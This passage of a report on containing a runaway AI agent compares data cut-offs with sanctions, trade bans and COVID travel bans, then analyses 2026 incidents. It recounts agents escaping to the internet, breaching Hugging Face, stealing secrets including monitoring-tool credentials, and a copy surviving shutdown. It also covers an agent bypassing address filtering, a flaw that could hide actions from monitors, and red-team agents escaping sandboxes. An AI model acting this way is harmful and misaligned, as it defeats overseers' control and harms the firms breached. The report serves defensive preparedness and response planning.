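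Responders could cut off one data centre, or one company's outgoing traffic, without disrupting most foreign users, but only if they know where the agent is running.

### What a partial cut still gains

Even an incomplete cut can be worth making because it gives responders time. By the delay formula, a cut as tight as Iran's would delay a problem that doubles every six hours by more than a day and a half, which is a long time for a team that already knows what to look for. However, the Bitcoin figures suggest that a larger share of small messages than of total traffic gets through, which would shorten the delay.

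Partial cuts should work better against large files. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10–20 biggest exchange points and certain groups of undersea cables would disrupt most internet traffic and seriously hinder an AI trying to copy itself abroad. A cap on outgoing traffic, set beforehand, could do something similar at a single site. A data centre sending text to 100,000 users at once, at 400 bytes a second each, uses 320 megabits per second. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at 400 megabits per second, a thief who avoids disturbing customers has 80 left, and a terabyte takes 28 hours to send instead of 13 minutes. The cap would not hinder the agent's commands, and sites that send out video or large datasets could not use one so low.

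An organization can also disconnect temporarily. Madory found that from 11 January, Pars Oil & Gas, an Iranian state company, withdrew its routes at about 5 pm every day and restored them at 8 am. This schedule keeps foreign connections open during the working day and closes them when fewer staff are watching. An agent could wait until morning, but more people would then be there to notice its actions.

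Cutting data links can also put pressure on whoever runs the system. People got around Italy's ban, but OpenAI agreed to changes within a month because it wanted to restore service. This pressure works only if the company still controls its model. If it has lost control, the delay from cutting links helps only if responders use it to find and stop the agent, so they need a way to reach one another that doesn't depend on those links.

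## Past economic cut-offs and what leaked through

Governments have cut trade and payments between countries far more often than they have cut data links. Customs offices and payment systems kept records during these cuts, so economists have been able to measure how much of each flow stopped and what continued by other routes. The episodes in this section are all analogies, because people ordered the cuts against other people or against a virus, and no AI acted without authorization in any of them.

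Sanctions research often counts leakage and replacement together, but only leakage matters for containing an AI. A sanctioned flow leaks when a German machine reaches Moscow through Kyrgyzstan, and it is replaced when Moscow buys a Chinese machine instead. Replacement can defeat a sanction, because the aim is to deprive the buyer of machines. Containment aims to keep one particular AI out, so a substitute from elsewhere doesn't defeat it.

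### Russian banks and Russia's reserves

Banks use the SWIFT network to send one another payment instructions. SWIFT doesn't move money itself, but a bank without it has to send instructions by slower or less widely accepted means. The EU adopted a ban on seven Russian banks using SWIFT on 1 March 2022, five days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and it took effect on 14 March. Three more banks were cut off on 14 June, including Sberbank, the largest in Russia.

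In *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024) measured how sanctions affected payments through TARGET2, then the euro area central banks' system for large payments. They compared the daily payments of sanctioned Russian banks with those of other Russian banks to remove the effects of shocks that hit all of them at once.

| Measure against a bank | Fall in its euro payments |
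|---|---|
| Ban on raising money in the EU, 2014 | 50–59% |
| Ban on raising money in the EU, 2022 | About 90% |
| Freeze on its funds, 2022 | About 99% |
| Exclusion from SWIFT, 2022 | 99.9% |

Payments fell by about 99% between the announcement of the SWIFT ban and the day it took effect. Russian banks could not join the euro system directly, so each payment passed through a correspondent, a European bank that handles payments for a foreign one. The correspondents had little reason to keep serving customers they were about to lose, and they had to answer to a nearby regulator.

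The 99.9% covers only euro payments in one system. Drott and colleagues caution that they cannot rule out evasion through other systems, such as China's CIPS. They found no general rise in payments by Russian banks that had escaped sanctions, which suggests that the sanctioned banks' business did not simply move to them. But they compared those banks with banks in countries such as Armenia and Kazakhstan, so the comparison would hide a rise that occurred in both groups. The EU also deliberately left Gazprombank, which handled payments for Russian gas, connected, and it still was a year later.

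The freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves was faster. On 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion, the EU banned all transactions related to managing them (EEAS, *Immobilised Russian assets*). The EU and its allies blocked about $300 billion, roughly half of Russia's reserves. The other half was mostly Chinese currency and gold held in Russia, which the sanctioning countries could not freeze. Euronews (2025) puts the EU's part at €210 billion, of which €185 billion was at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks.

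Nothing is known to have leaked from this freeze of Russian assets in more than four years. Holding the assets has also earned more than it has cost. According to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026), the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures cost Euroclear €27 million in lost income and €233 million in direct costs in 2026, while the assets earned €3.6 billion in interest. Most of that interest goes to support Ukraine. The larger risk is legal, as Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) reports that a Moscow court upheld the Russian central bank's €200 billion claim against Euroclear, which disputes it.

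Each renewal of the freeze originally needed every EU member's consent. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze open-ended under a treaty article that requires only a qualified majority. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, calls this a legal workaround that carries its own risks.

The effect on European banks was less visible. Naked Capitalism's *Geopolitics as a Monetary Shock* (2026) summarizes research by Fecht and colleagues, who found that banks with borrowers in Russia and Belarus ended up with stranded assets. Their funding became more expensive and they lent less, when interest rates were about to rise anyway.

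### Goods that vanished on the way to Armenia

The EU had most of its first export bans in place by mid-March 2022. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) uses monthly customs data to show that EU and British exports to Russia more than halved. At the same time, exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can pass between them with few checks.

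The new routes appeared within two to four months. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries began to outpace exports of other goods in April 2022, about a month after the bans, and the gap widened until the end of summer.

Around half of the unusual trade with the three countries never reached its stated destination. An exporter would declare a shipment of engine parts for Kyrgyzstan, but the lorry would unload it in Russia, which saved the smugglers the cost of driving to Central Asia and back. Chupilkin and colleagues detected this by comparing the exports that European countries recorded with the arrivals that the three countries recorded. For one category of engine parts, recorded arrivals fell from 95% of recorded exports in 2021 to 17% in 2022.

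In total, the detour through the three countries replaced only about 10% of the lost direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. If direct exports of a product fell from 100 to 30, for example, the detour would add 7, so 37% of the original trade would still get through. But in more than 450 product lines, the extra exports to the three countries were more than half as large as the fall in direct exports to Russia, and for laptops they were larger than the fall.

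After the 2022 sanctions on Russia, exports from China and Türkiye filled more of the gap than smuggling did. These exports dipped in March and April 2022, then rose well above their old level. They were mainly replacements for the sanctioned goods, which is why a sanction can disappoint those who imposed it even when few of the sanctioned goods leak through.

After the EU banned the transit through Russia of goods with military uses in February 2023, trade lost in transit in those goods shrank relative to other goods but did not stop. Goods whose sellers usually rely on letters of credit, a form of bank guarantee, leaked less, probably because the banks at both ends check the parties. By 2025 intermediaries seem to have adapted again. bne IntelliNews describes a report which found that shipments from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia had increased that year for some goods on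 a high-priority list that includes electronics and machine tools.

The cost to the sanctioning countries is hard to isolate. For 2022, *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (2026) treats sanctions, Russian supply cuts, the search for new energy supplies and government aid as a bundle, and does not claim to separate their effects. The clearest earlier evidence comes from 2014, when the sanctioning countries lost sizable exports under narrower sanctions, most of them from the EU.

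### Europe's loss of Russian gas

Russia made most of the cuts in this episode, and they hurt Europe. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, held back extra sales in the second half of 2021 and left its European storage sites unusually empty. In April 2022 it cut off Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused to pay in roubles. It reduced flows through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, and stopped them at the end of August. Explosions wrecked the pipeline in September.

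The EU imported about 150 billion cubic metres of Russian gas in 2021 and 43 billion in 2023, by the European Commission's count, a leakage of 29% after a cut that took roughly a year. In 2024 imports rose to about 52 billion, or 35% of the 2021 level. Gas had kept flowing through Ukraine, even though it was at war with Russia, and through the TurkStream pipeline under the Black Sea. Tanker deliveries of Russian liquefied gas grew. The route through Ukraine closed on 1 January 2025, when the transit contract expired and Ukraine declined to renew it. In December 2025 the EU agreed to phase out the remaining imports by late 2027, nearly six years after the invasion.

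Europe got through the winter of 2022 by buying liquefied gas from other countries and using less. Germany, which had no terminal for such gas, opened its first in December 2022. Prices on the main European gas market had passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August, more than ten times their usual pre-crisis level. The think tank Bruegel counted over €600 billion that European governments set aside to shield households and firms. In March 2022, economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann had estimated that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of GDP, while some industrial leaders predicted far worse. Germany avoided a deep recession, which fits the economists' estimate better, although the cut-off was more gradual than the one they had modelled and the following winter was mild.

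### Qatar in 2017

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar and closed their land, sea and air links with it. Qatar's only land border is with Saudi Arabia, and about 40% of Qatar's food had come across it. Direct trade with the four countries immediately fell to almost nothing. Qatar's total imports in June were about 40% lower than a year before.

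Türkiye and Iran sent food by air within days. Shipping lines that had unloaded in Dubai moved to ports in Oman, and larger ships began to sail directly to Qatar's new Hamad Port. By the autumn Qatar's imports were close to their old level, although the blockade lasted until January 2021. Foreigners quickly withdrew tens of billions of dollars from Qatari banks. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that the state had to put in nearly $40 billion during the first two months, which few other countries could have done.

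The countries blockading Qatar did not cut the trade that would have cost them the most. An undersea pipeline from Qatar supplied a large share of the Emirates' gas, and neither side closed it during the blockade.

### Tariffs and magnets in 2025

Between 2 and 10 April 2025 the United States raised its new tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China responded with tariffs of 125%. Those rates made much of the trade unprofitable, but they did not stop it entirely. The old rate still applied to goods already at sea, and on 11 April the US exempted smartphones, computers and chips from the highest tariffs. Chinese customs reported that exports to the US in April were 21% lower than a year earlier, and in May about 35% lower.

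Both governments backed down after about five weeks. From 14 May the American rate fell to 30% and the Chinese rate to 10%. China's exports to the US were still about 20% lower over the whole of 2025, but its total exports grew by more than 5%, helped by sales to South-East Asia. Customs data cannot show how much of what South-East Asia bought went on to American buyers, and in August the US added a 40% tariff on goods it judged to have been rerouted through other countries. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later estimated that American firms and consumers bore nearly 90% of the cost of the 2025 tariffs.

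China's other measure was narrower and worked better. On 4 April it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets that contain them. Car motors, wind turbines and missiles need these magnets, and China makes around 90% of the world's supply. Exports remained legal, but officials approved licences slowly. Magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year earlier, and those to the US were down 93%. Ford halted production at a Chicago plant for a week. After the two governments reached an understanding in June, licences came faster, and by August exports had passed their level before the controls. China kept the licensing system, so it can restrict exports again.

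How well such a cut would have held for a year is unknown, but an older one gives some indication. In December 2024, China banned exports to the US of antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition. Reuters found that over the next five months the US imported more antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico than in almost all of the previous three years.

### The Wuhan travel ban and the delay formula

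On 23 January 2020 the Chinese authorities closed the routes out of Wuhan, the city where COVID-19 began. The virus copied itself, as a spreading AI might, so the episode can test the delay formula.

Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, simulated infections and travel between more than 3,200 areas of the world and fitted the simulation to early cases found abroad. They estimate that the ban reduced the cases exported from mainland China by 77% in early February. That is the difference between two simulated histories and not a count. It agrees with a separate estimate from confirmed cases abroad, in *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics*, of 226 fewer cases in 11 days, or 70%. Infections were doubling every 4.2 days. With a leakage of 0.23, the formula gives

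4.2 × log₂(1/0.23) ≈ 9 days.

Other studies found shorter delays than the formula predicts. For the second study's 70% reduction, the formula predicts that a major epidemic in Japan would be delayed by about a week, but the study estimated a median delay of two days, and less than one in some scenarios. The gap was wider inside China. Quilty, Diamond and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the geographical spread of COVID-19*, used phone location data to show that daily travel out of Wuhan fell by 92.7%. The formula predicts that this would delay the epidemic elsewhere by 16 days, but Chinazzi and colleagues estimated a delay of about three.

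By 23 January the virus was already spreading on its own outside the area under the travel ban, and in that case the formula overstates the delay. *Impact of international travel and border control measures on the global spread* estimates that the first infected traveller most likely left mainland China 23 days before the ban. Quilty and colleagues estimate that Beijing and Chongqing each already had about 4,000 local infections. Tian et al., in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, found that the ban came too late to keep the virus out of 262 cities.

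A small change repairs the formula. Let *s* be the share of new cases on the far side that would arise from local spread whatever happens at the border. A cut with leakage *L* then removes only part of the rest, and the leakage that counts is

*L′* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *L*.

| Share of far-side cases that spread locally | Leakage that counts, after a 92.7% cut | Delay at a doubling time of 4.2 days |
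|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 16 days |
| 50% | 0.54 | 4 days |
| 90% | 0.91 | 14 hours |

This correction is rough, since *s* changes from day to day, but it is close to how Chinazzi and colleagues reason. In their simulation, the ban had lowered infections elsewhere in China by about 10% as of 31 January, with reductions of 1% to 58% in particular places. They convert those reductions into a delay of one to six days. A responder who puts the fall in traffic into the formula, instead of the fall in far-side growth, will greatly overestimate the delay.

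*Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* also supports the formula's shape. It models the flu pandemic that began in Mexico and finds that the delay grows with the logarithm of the travel reduction but stays under 20 days for every country, even when restrictions start weeks earlier.

Slowing COVID-19 transmission at the source reduced projected case exports more than tightening travel restrictions did. Chinazzi and colleagues projected that, with transmission unchanged, 170 detected cases a day would arrive abroad by 1 March 2020 if travel to and from China were cut by 40%, and 35 if it were cut by 90%. If transmission also fell by a quarter, the 40% cut would bring the number down to 26.

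The strongest evidence against this pessimism comes from Yang, Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of International Travel Controls for Delaying Local Outbreaks of COVID-19*. In data from 165 countries, early travel controls were associated with a mean delay of five weeks in the first peak. The study counts screening and quarantine for arrivals as travel controls, as well as closed borders, and the countries that acted early may also have been quick to restrict gatherings at home. Even so, five weeks is too much to dismiss, and it suggests that a country can gain much more by restricting entry before the problem arrives than by waiting for the source to restrict exit. Quilty and colleagues saw a weaker version of this in China, where the travel ban may have helped smaller cities, which infected travellers reached later, but did not help the big ones.

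### Patterns across the episodes

| Cut | Time to take effect | Direct flow stopped | After about a month | After about a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian banks from SWIFT | 13 days | 99.9% of their euro payments | Under 0.1% in the euro system | The same, on average |
| Russian reserves | 4 days | All that the sanctioning countries held | No known leak | No known leak |
| EU and UK exports to Russia | About 3 weeks | More than half | First detours through neighbours | Detours equal to 10% of the lost sanctioned goods |
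| Russian gas to the EU | About a year | 71% | Two pipeline routes and tankers open | 29% in 2023, 35% in 2024 |
| Qatar's links with four neighbours | Same day | Nearly all direct trade | New air and sea routes | Total imports near normal |
| Chinese exports to the US | 8 days | 35% at the low point | 65% or more | 80%, after tariffs eased |
| Chinese magnet exports | Same day | 74% at the low point | About half | Controls eased, trade recovered |
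| Travel out of Wuhan | 5 days | 93% of travellers | Exported cases growing again | Not applicable |

Financial cuts were the most complete, and they lasted. Goods can also be stopped quickly. Saudi Arabia closed a land border in a day, and China stopped three-quarters of its magnet exports by requiring export licences. In each of the tight cuts, a few organizations, all answerable to the government that ordered the cut, had to approve each transaction. European correspondent banks, Euroclear and Chinese customs all had this role. The EU's export bans depended on thousands of exporters and hauliers, and on customs officers in countries that had no part in the sanctions.

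Leakage grew where someone could find a new route and keep the profit, as Kyrgyz traders, antimony dealers and sellers of Russian liquefied gas did within months. There were exceptions. The flow of military-use goods through Russia shrank after the EU changed its transit rules, the euro system stayed closed to the excluded banks, and gas imports fell again when Ukraine shut its pipeline. Leakage seems to rise until the side that imposed the cut-off pays attention again.

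Firms that carry out sanctions tend to block more than the law requires and sometimes keep their blocks after the sanctions end, according to *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024). Anthropic similarly suspended Fable 5 for everyone, not just foreign users. Over-compliance lowers leakage at first, but it makes a cut-off harder to reverse, and a government that has seen this happen may hesitate longer before the next one.

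The intended gaps mattered at least as much as the smuggling. Governments left Gazprombank, the pipeline to the Emirates and smartphones out of their cut-offs because including them would have hurt their own side. Cut-offs also lasted longer when they did less harm to the side imposing them. The US tariffs hurt American buyers and were eased in five weeks, while the frozen reserves earn money for the side that froze them and have stayed frozen for more than four years.

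The detours may be easier to watch than their number suggests. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) uses a model of world trade to simulate 40 randomly chosen breaks between pairs of countries. The largest 0.1% of the links that gained trade carried 58% of the gain, because displaced trade goes to relationships that are already big enough to take it. If traffic around a blocked data link behaved the same way, a few large carriers would be the ones to watch. Nobody has tested this, and an agent that wants to stay hidden might prefer a small route.

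### Where the comparison breaks down

Sanctions fail partly because people on both sides want them to. Chupilkin and colleagues found that average prices of goods sent from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to Russia rose by around 70%. Rerouting trade through two of those countries was worth 8–11% of their GDP. An AI that has escaped its operators has no such customers, and the government of the country it is heading for will usually want to help stop it and can block traffic at its own end.

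That help matters less than it seems if individuals still gain from the flow. Russia banned most Western food in August 2014 and had strong reasons to enforce the ban at its own border. *Russian Agricultural Industry under Sanction Wars* (Lukyanova and Zeynalov, 2022) estimates that imports of the affected foods almost halved over two years. But EU food kept arriving through Belarus. People also benefit from an AI agent that does useful work. Employees may keep using a banned assistant, as many Italians tried to do with ChatGPT, and laboratories that copy a model's answers have kept opening new accounts. A cut-off would have the fewest opponents when the AI's harm is obvious and falls on the people who would have to comply.

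Data can also get through with far fewer openings than goods. A sanctioned factory needs parts every week, so a 90% cut hurts it, but a model's weights have to cross only once. If a government cut traffic on a 10-gigabit-per-second link as sharply as the EU cut off Russian banks from the euro system, the remaining 0.1% could still carry a terabyte of weights in about nine days.

New routes also form at different speeds. Traders needed two to four months to build a detour through Central Asia, and Qatar needed about three to restore its imports. Internet traffic finds another path in seconds or minutes, if one exists, so an incomplete cut may leak almost immediately. Banks also know their customers' names and must check them before a payment goes through, whereas network operators carry encrypted traffic without knowing who or what sent it. Past payment cut-offs are therefore the better guide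 to services that check identity before they act, such as cloud accounts and hosted models, and past trade cut-offs are the better guide to open networks.

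## Noticing a spread and ordering a cut

When an AI agent spreads, the time to cut it off includes noticing the agent, tracing where it comes from, settling who may act, making the cut and then checking that it worked. A bank that enforces a payment ban, by contrast, already knows whose payments to stop.

The 2026 incidents in this section involved AI systems acting without authorization, and the developers paused because of such incidents or because they feared new ones. The older government actions and the ordinary outage at OpenAI are analogies.

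### Where the time went

OpenAI published enough times for the Hugging Face attack to show how long each step took.

| Step | What ended it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An alert on 19 July | 11.5 days from the agents' return to the internet |
| Tracing and deciding | Staff began to stop the test runs | 5.5 hours |
| Acting | OpenAI had locked the weights of the research model's family | About 4 days |
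| Checking | Staff found and shut down a version they had missed | About 6 days |

Noticing also took longest in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, at about three days, and in the Medicare case, at up to 54.

The result for OpenAI depends on the starting date used. Agents first reached the internet on 26 May, 54 days before the July alert, and some staff knew at about that time. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explains that the leaders who handled the proxy's compromise in early July did not know how significant the agents' message board was. Counting from 26 May, people noticed fairly early, and the delay was in getting the warning to someone who understood it and could order a stop.

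The source was hard to trace because the evidence was split between OpenAI and Hugging Face, which did not connect their investigations until 20 July. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of OpenAI's proxy server. If Hugging Face had already found that name when OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July, the companies could have identified the source three days earlier by comparing records.

The 5.5 hours between the alert and the first stop also gave the agents time to do more harm. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An intruder with such credentials might be able to stop the tool from detecting its activity, so responders can't rely on the tool alone to check that a cut has worked.

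*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, in Business Standard, describes a training run on 20 September in which an agent had to identify the author of a blog post without live internet access. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send 18 questions to an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert.

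### The 30-minute rule

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by OpenAI, describes a monitoring system that inspects models' internal activity, reasoning and use of tools. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, a default that OpenAI set after the July attack.

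In July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is at least nine days earlier than the real alert. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate may overstate how well they would catch something unfamiliar.

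Accounts differ on how automatic the rule was. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that an unresolved alert would trigger an automatic pause, and that Anthropic had built a similar tool. According to OpenAI's late-August report, the company relied on staff to pause the activity and was still developing automatic termination. The September incident suggests that the automatic pause was not yet dependable.

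Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it watches, according to OpenAI. It became mandatory for training and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator without that much computing to spare would have to watch fewer runs or accept slower detection.

### What the developers stopped

OpenAI's response covered much more than the runs that attacked Hugging Face. By 23 July it had moved to quarantine the research model, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives. It put the saved versions in restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys, but staff found another version still running on 29 July. OpenAI missed it despite having full control of these computers, so a search across many firms would probably miss more.

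Later pauses affected models that had taken no part in the attack. Several involved reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

| What OpenAI paused | When it lifted the pause |
|---|---|
| Research use of its most advanced models with code or internet tools, from July | In stages, as each kind of work met new security rules |
| RL training of models intended for release | After two weeks, by 18 August |
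| Its largest planned RL run | 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, from September | 1 October |

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The cost of the pauses is harder to estimate because smaller-scale training and customer products continued. When OpenAI restarted the largest run, it still held back some smaller experiments (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

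Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations closed the route by which its models had reached outside companies. It also had a safety drawback, because such tests are one way to learn what a model can do before release.

The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. OpenAI did not resume training the model whose agent had questioned the chatbot.

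OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three months after the first cut, while checking was still under way. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

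### Who can order a cut from outside

No government ordered these pauses. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the administration of the delay voluntarily. Governments have some legal powers to intervene, but most are better suited to released products than to experiments inside a laboratory.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a model and ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unless the case is too urgent, the provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before such a measure, which is longer than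 the July attack on Hugging Face lasted (less than a week).

The Act's duties for general-purpose models generally begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. The research model behind the July attack was for internal use, so the Commission probably could not have ordered OpenAI to stop it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and was on sale, but withdrawing it from European customers would not have stopped the test runs.

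The US government can move faster, as the same-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. But no general federal law appears to let an agency stop a model because its developer has lost control of it. Agencies would have to adapt powers over exports, foreign transactions or computer crime.

Courts can authorize action on private computers. In April 2021, a US court let the FBI delete hackers' remote-access tools from hundreds of email servers without first asking the owners. About six weeks earlier, Microsoft had disclosed the flaws the hackers used. A similar warrant might help remove an agent's leftover access from companies that don't know they have a problem.

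States have less direct power. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let the state switch off a model. The deadline also starts only after discovery, so it cannot speed up discovery itself, the step that took longest in July. OpenAI has called for an amendment that would require monitoring during training and evaluation, which could speed it up.

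Authorities have more trouble acting against a cloud provider, because an order to stop its service also harms customers who have done nothing wrong. The EU's rules for financial technology avoid part of this problem by letting national authorities, as a last resort, tell financial firms to suspend their use of a critical provider's service. A suspension protects those firms, but it would not stop an agent running in the provider's control plane.

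A foreign developer may refuse an order. The AI Act requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, which gives officials someone to contact but no access to the servers. A government can also forbid its own residents to deal with the developer. The US did this to the Russian security company Kaspersky in June 2024, but let it keep sending updates to existing US customers for about 100 days so that they could switch. An emergency order could allow less time, but those customers would then lose their protection before they had a replacement.

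### Preparedness plans

Most of these powers assume somebody has already decided an emergency exists. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended a shared definition with detection criteria, escalation procedures that developers rehearse regularly, and fast, flexible containment measures. They also asked governments to consider mandatory incident reporting and to protect whistleblowers.

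Some of these measures now exist, though there is no evidence that RAND's study prompted them. California has mandatory reporting and whistleblower protections. OpenAI is adding severity levels and an escalation procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan, and will specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. The plan also includes regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences, but it doesn't mention rehearsals for the people who would make these decisions.

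There is still no shared definition of loss of control. A US Senate bill that Stix and colleagues quote would include any system operating beyond the scope its operators intended. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack would qualify under the bill but not under that provision of SB 53, so officials using the two texts could disagree about whether there was a loss of control to respond to.

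The Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) severity scale offers a possible trigger for ordering a cut. In IST's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), one of the scale's creators explains that Level 3 differs from Level 4 mainly in whether people can still reverse the problem. A response plan based on this distinction should require action by Level 3. That rule is hard to apply during an attack, because responders may not learn that an agent has left copies or hidden accounts until after they try to remove it.

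### When one cut gets in the way of another

A cut can disable something that responders need for the next cut. For example, withdrawing a model also stops the security tools built on it, including the monitoring system if it uses the same model as the agents. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models.

Isolating a cloud region may contain an agent there, but it can also stop card payments in other countries, as the London power failure did. Cutting communications can leave responders unable to reach one another, but the agent may be able to listen in if the channels stay open. At Hugging Face, the agents had credentials for the staff messaging platform, so responders who used it to plan the cut might have alerted the agents.

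The best order for the cuts depends on how fast the problem grows. Suppose the agent at the freight company from this report's first example has six accounts on an outside freight exchange, each with a standing order that costs $100 a minute until somebody cancels it. The agent keeps opening new accounts while the company's network is connected.

Staff can disconnect the network in five minutes. Their security tool can list every account in 15 minutes, and they can then cancel all of them together in another ten. The tool runs on a hosted AI model, so it needs the network. If staff disconnect first, they must cancel the accounts by phone, one every 20 minutes.

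| Order of cuts | Cost if the agent opens an account every 12 minutes | Cost if it opens one every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect, then cancel by phone | $45,000 | $136,000 |
| List and cancel, then disconnect and phone about the rest | $18,900 | $291,000 |
| Disconnect, then list and cancel over a separate connection | $18,000 | $31,500 |

If the agent is slow, staff do better to use the tool first, because the tool catches all but one of the accounts. A fast agent opens 15 more accounts between the end of the listing and the disconnection, and the last of them costs money for five hours, so disconnecting first costs less than half as much.

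Giving the security tool a separate connection works better than either of the other plans at both speeds, because staff can disconnect at once and keep using the tool. The company has to set this up beforehand. During the incident, it may not know how fast the agent is opening accounts, and so may not know which of the other two plans to choose.

Lifting a cut can also do damage. OpenAI describes an outage in which a protective mechanism paused some of the systems that assign computing capacity to models, while other systems kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many servers out of service, disrupting service for about 30 minutes. No AI acted on its own in this outage, but a restart after a loss of control would also need careful handling of any queued changes.

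### The case against cutting quickly

Fast rules produce false alarms. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one is truly dangerous. If its monitor always catches that one but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, staff get about 100 false alarms for each real one. At 30 minutes each, checking them takes 50 staff hours a day. Tired staff may start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly. Stix and colleagues also worry that "crying wolf" over minor events will make people sceptical of the real danger.

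But even at these odds it can make sense to pause first. If stopping one run costs $10,000 an hour and a dangerous run would do $2 million of harm an hour, then under the rule for withdrawing a model, a pause during the investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 0.5%. Here it is about 1%. If the pause would stop a service and cost its customers $1 million an hour, the chance would have to be above 50%, so the same alarm can justify stopping one agent but not a whole product.

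False alarms already disrupt some bystanders' work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warns customers that its monitors may sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in products that other firms build on the model, the task stops. A narrow pause with a quick way to resume makes false alarms much less disruptive, though it also gives an agent a chance to persuade a careless user to let it continue.

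Competition can also make a firm hesitate, because one that expects to lose ground by stopping has a reason to demand stronger evidence first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were diverging over safety as both prepared to go public. OpenAI had paused, while Anthropic had just argued that it need not pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Rivalry didn't prevent pauses altogether, since Anthropic disclosed limited ones at the end of that month.

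People may also hesitate, with some reason, to use a switch they have never tested. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, and Knight Capital's staff added to its losses while trying to stop them. Drills would reveal some of these faults before an emergency, though they would interrupt work. The September pause served as an unplanned drill. Tests during the pause found ways out of the sandboxes that OpenAI had not known about, although stopping every top model had looked excessive because the agent had done no known damage. OpenAI could have run the same tests without a pause, but its agents would have kept working in sandboxes with those flaws.
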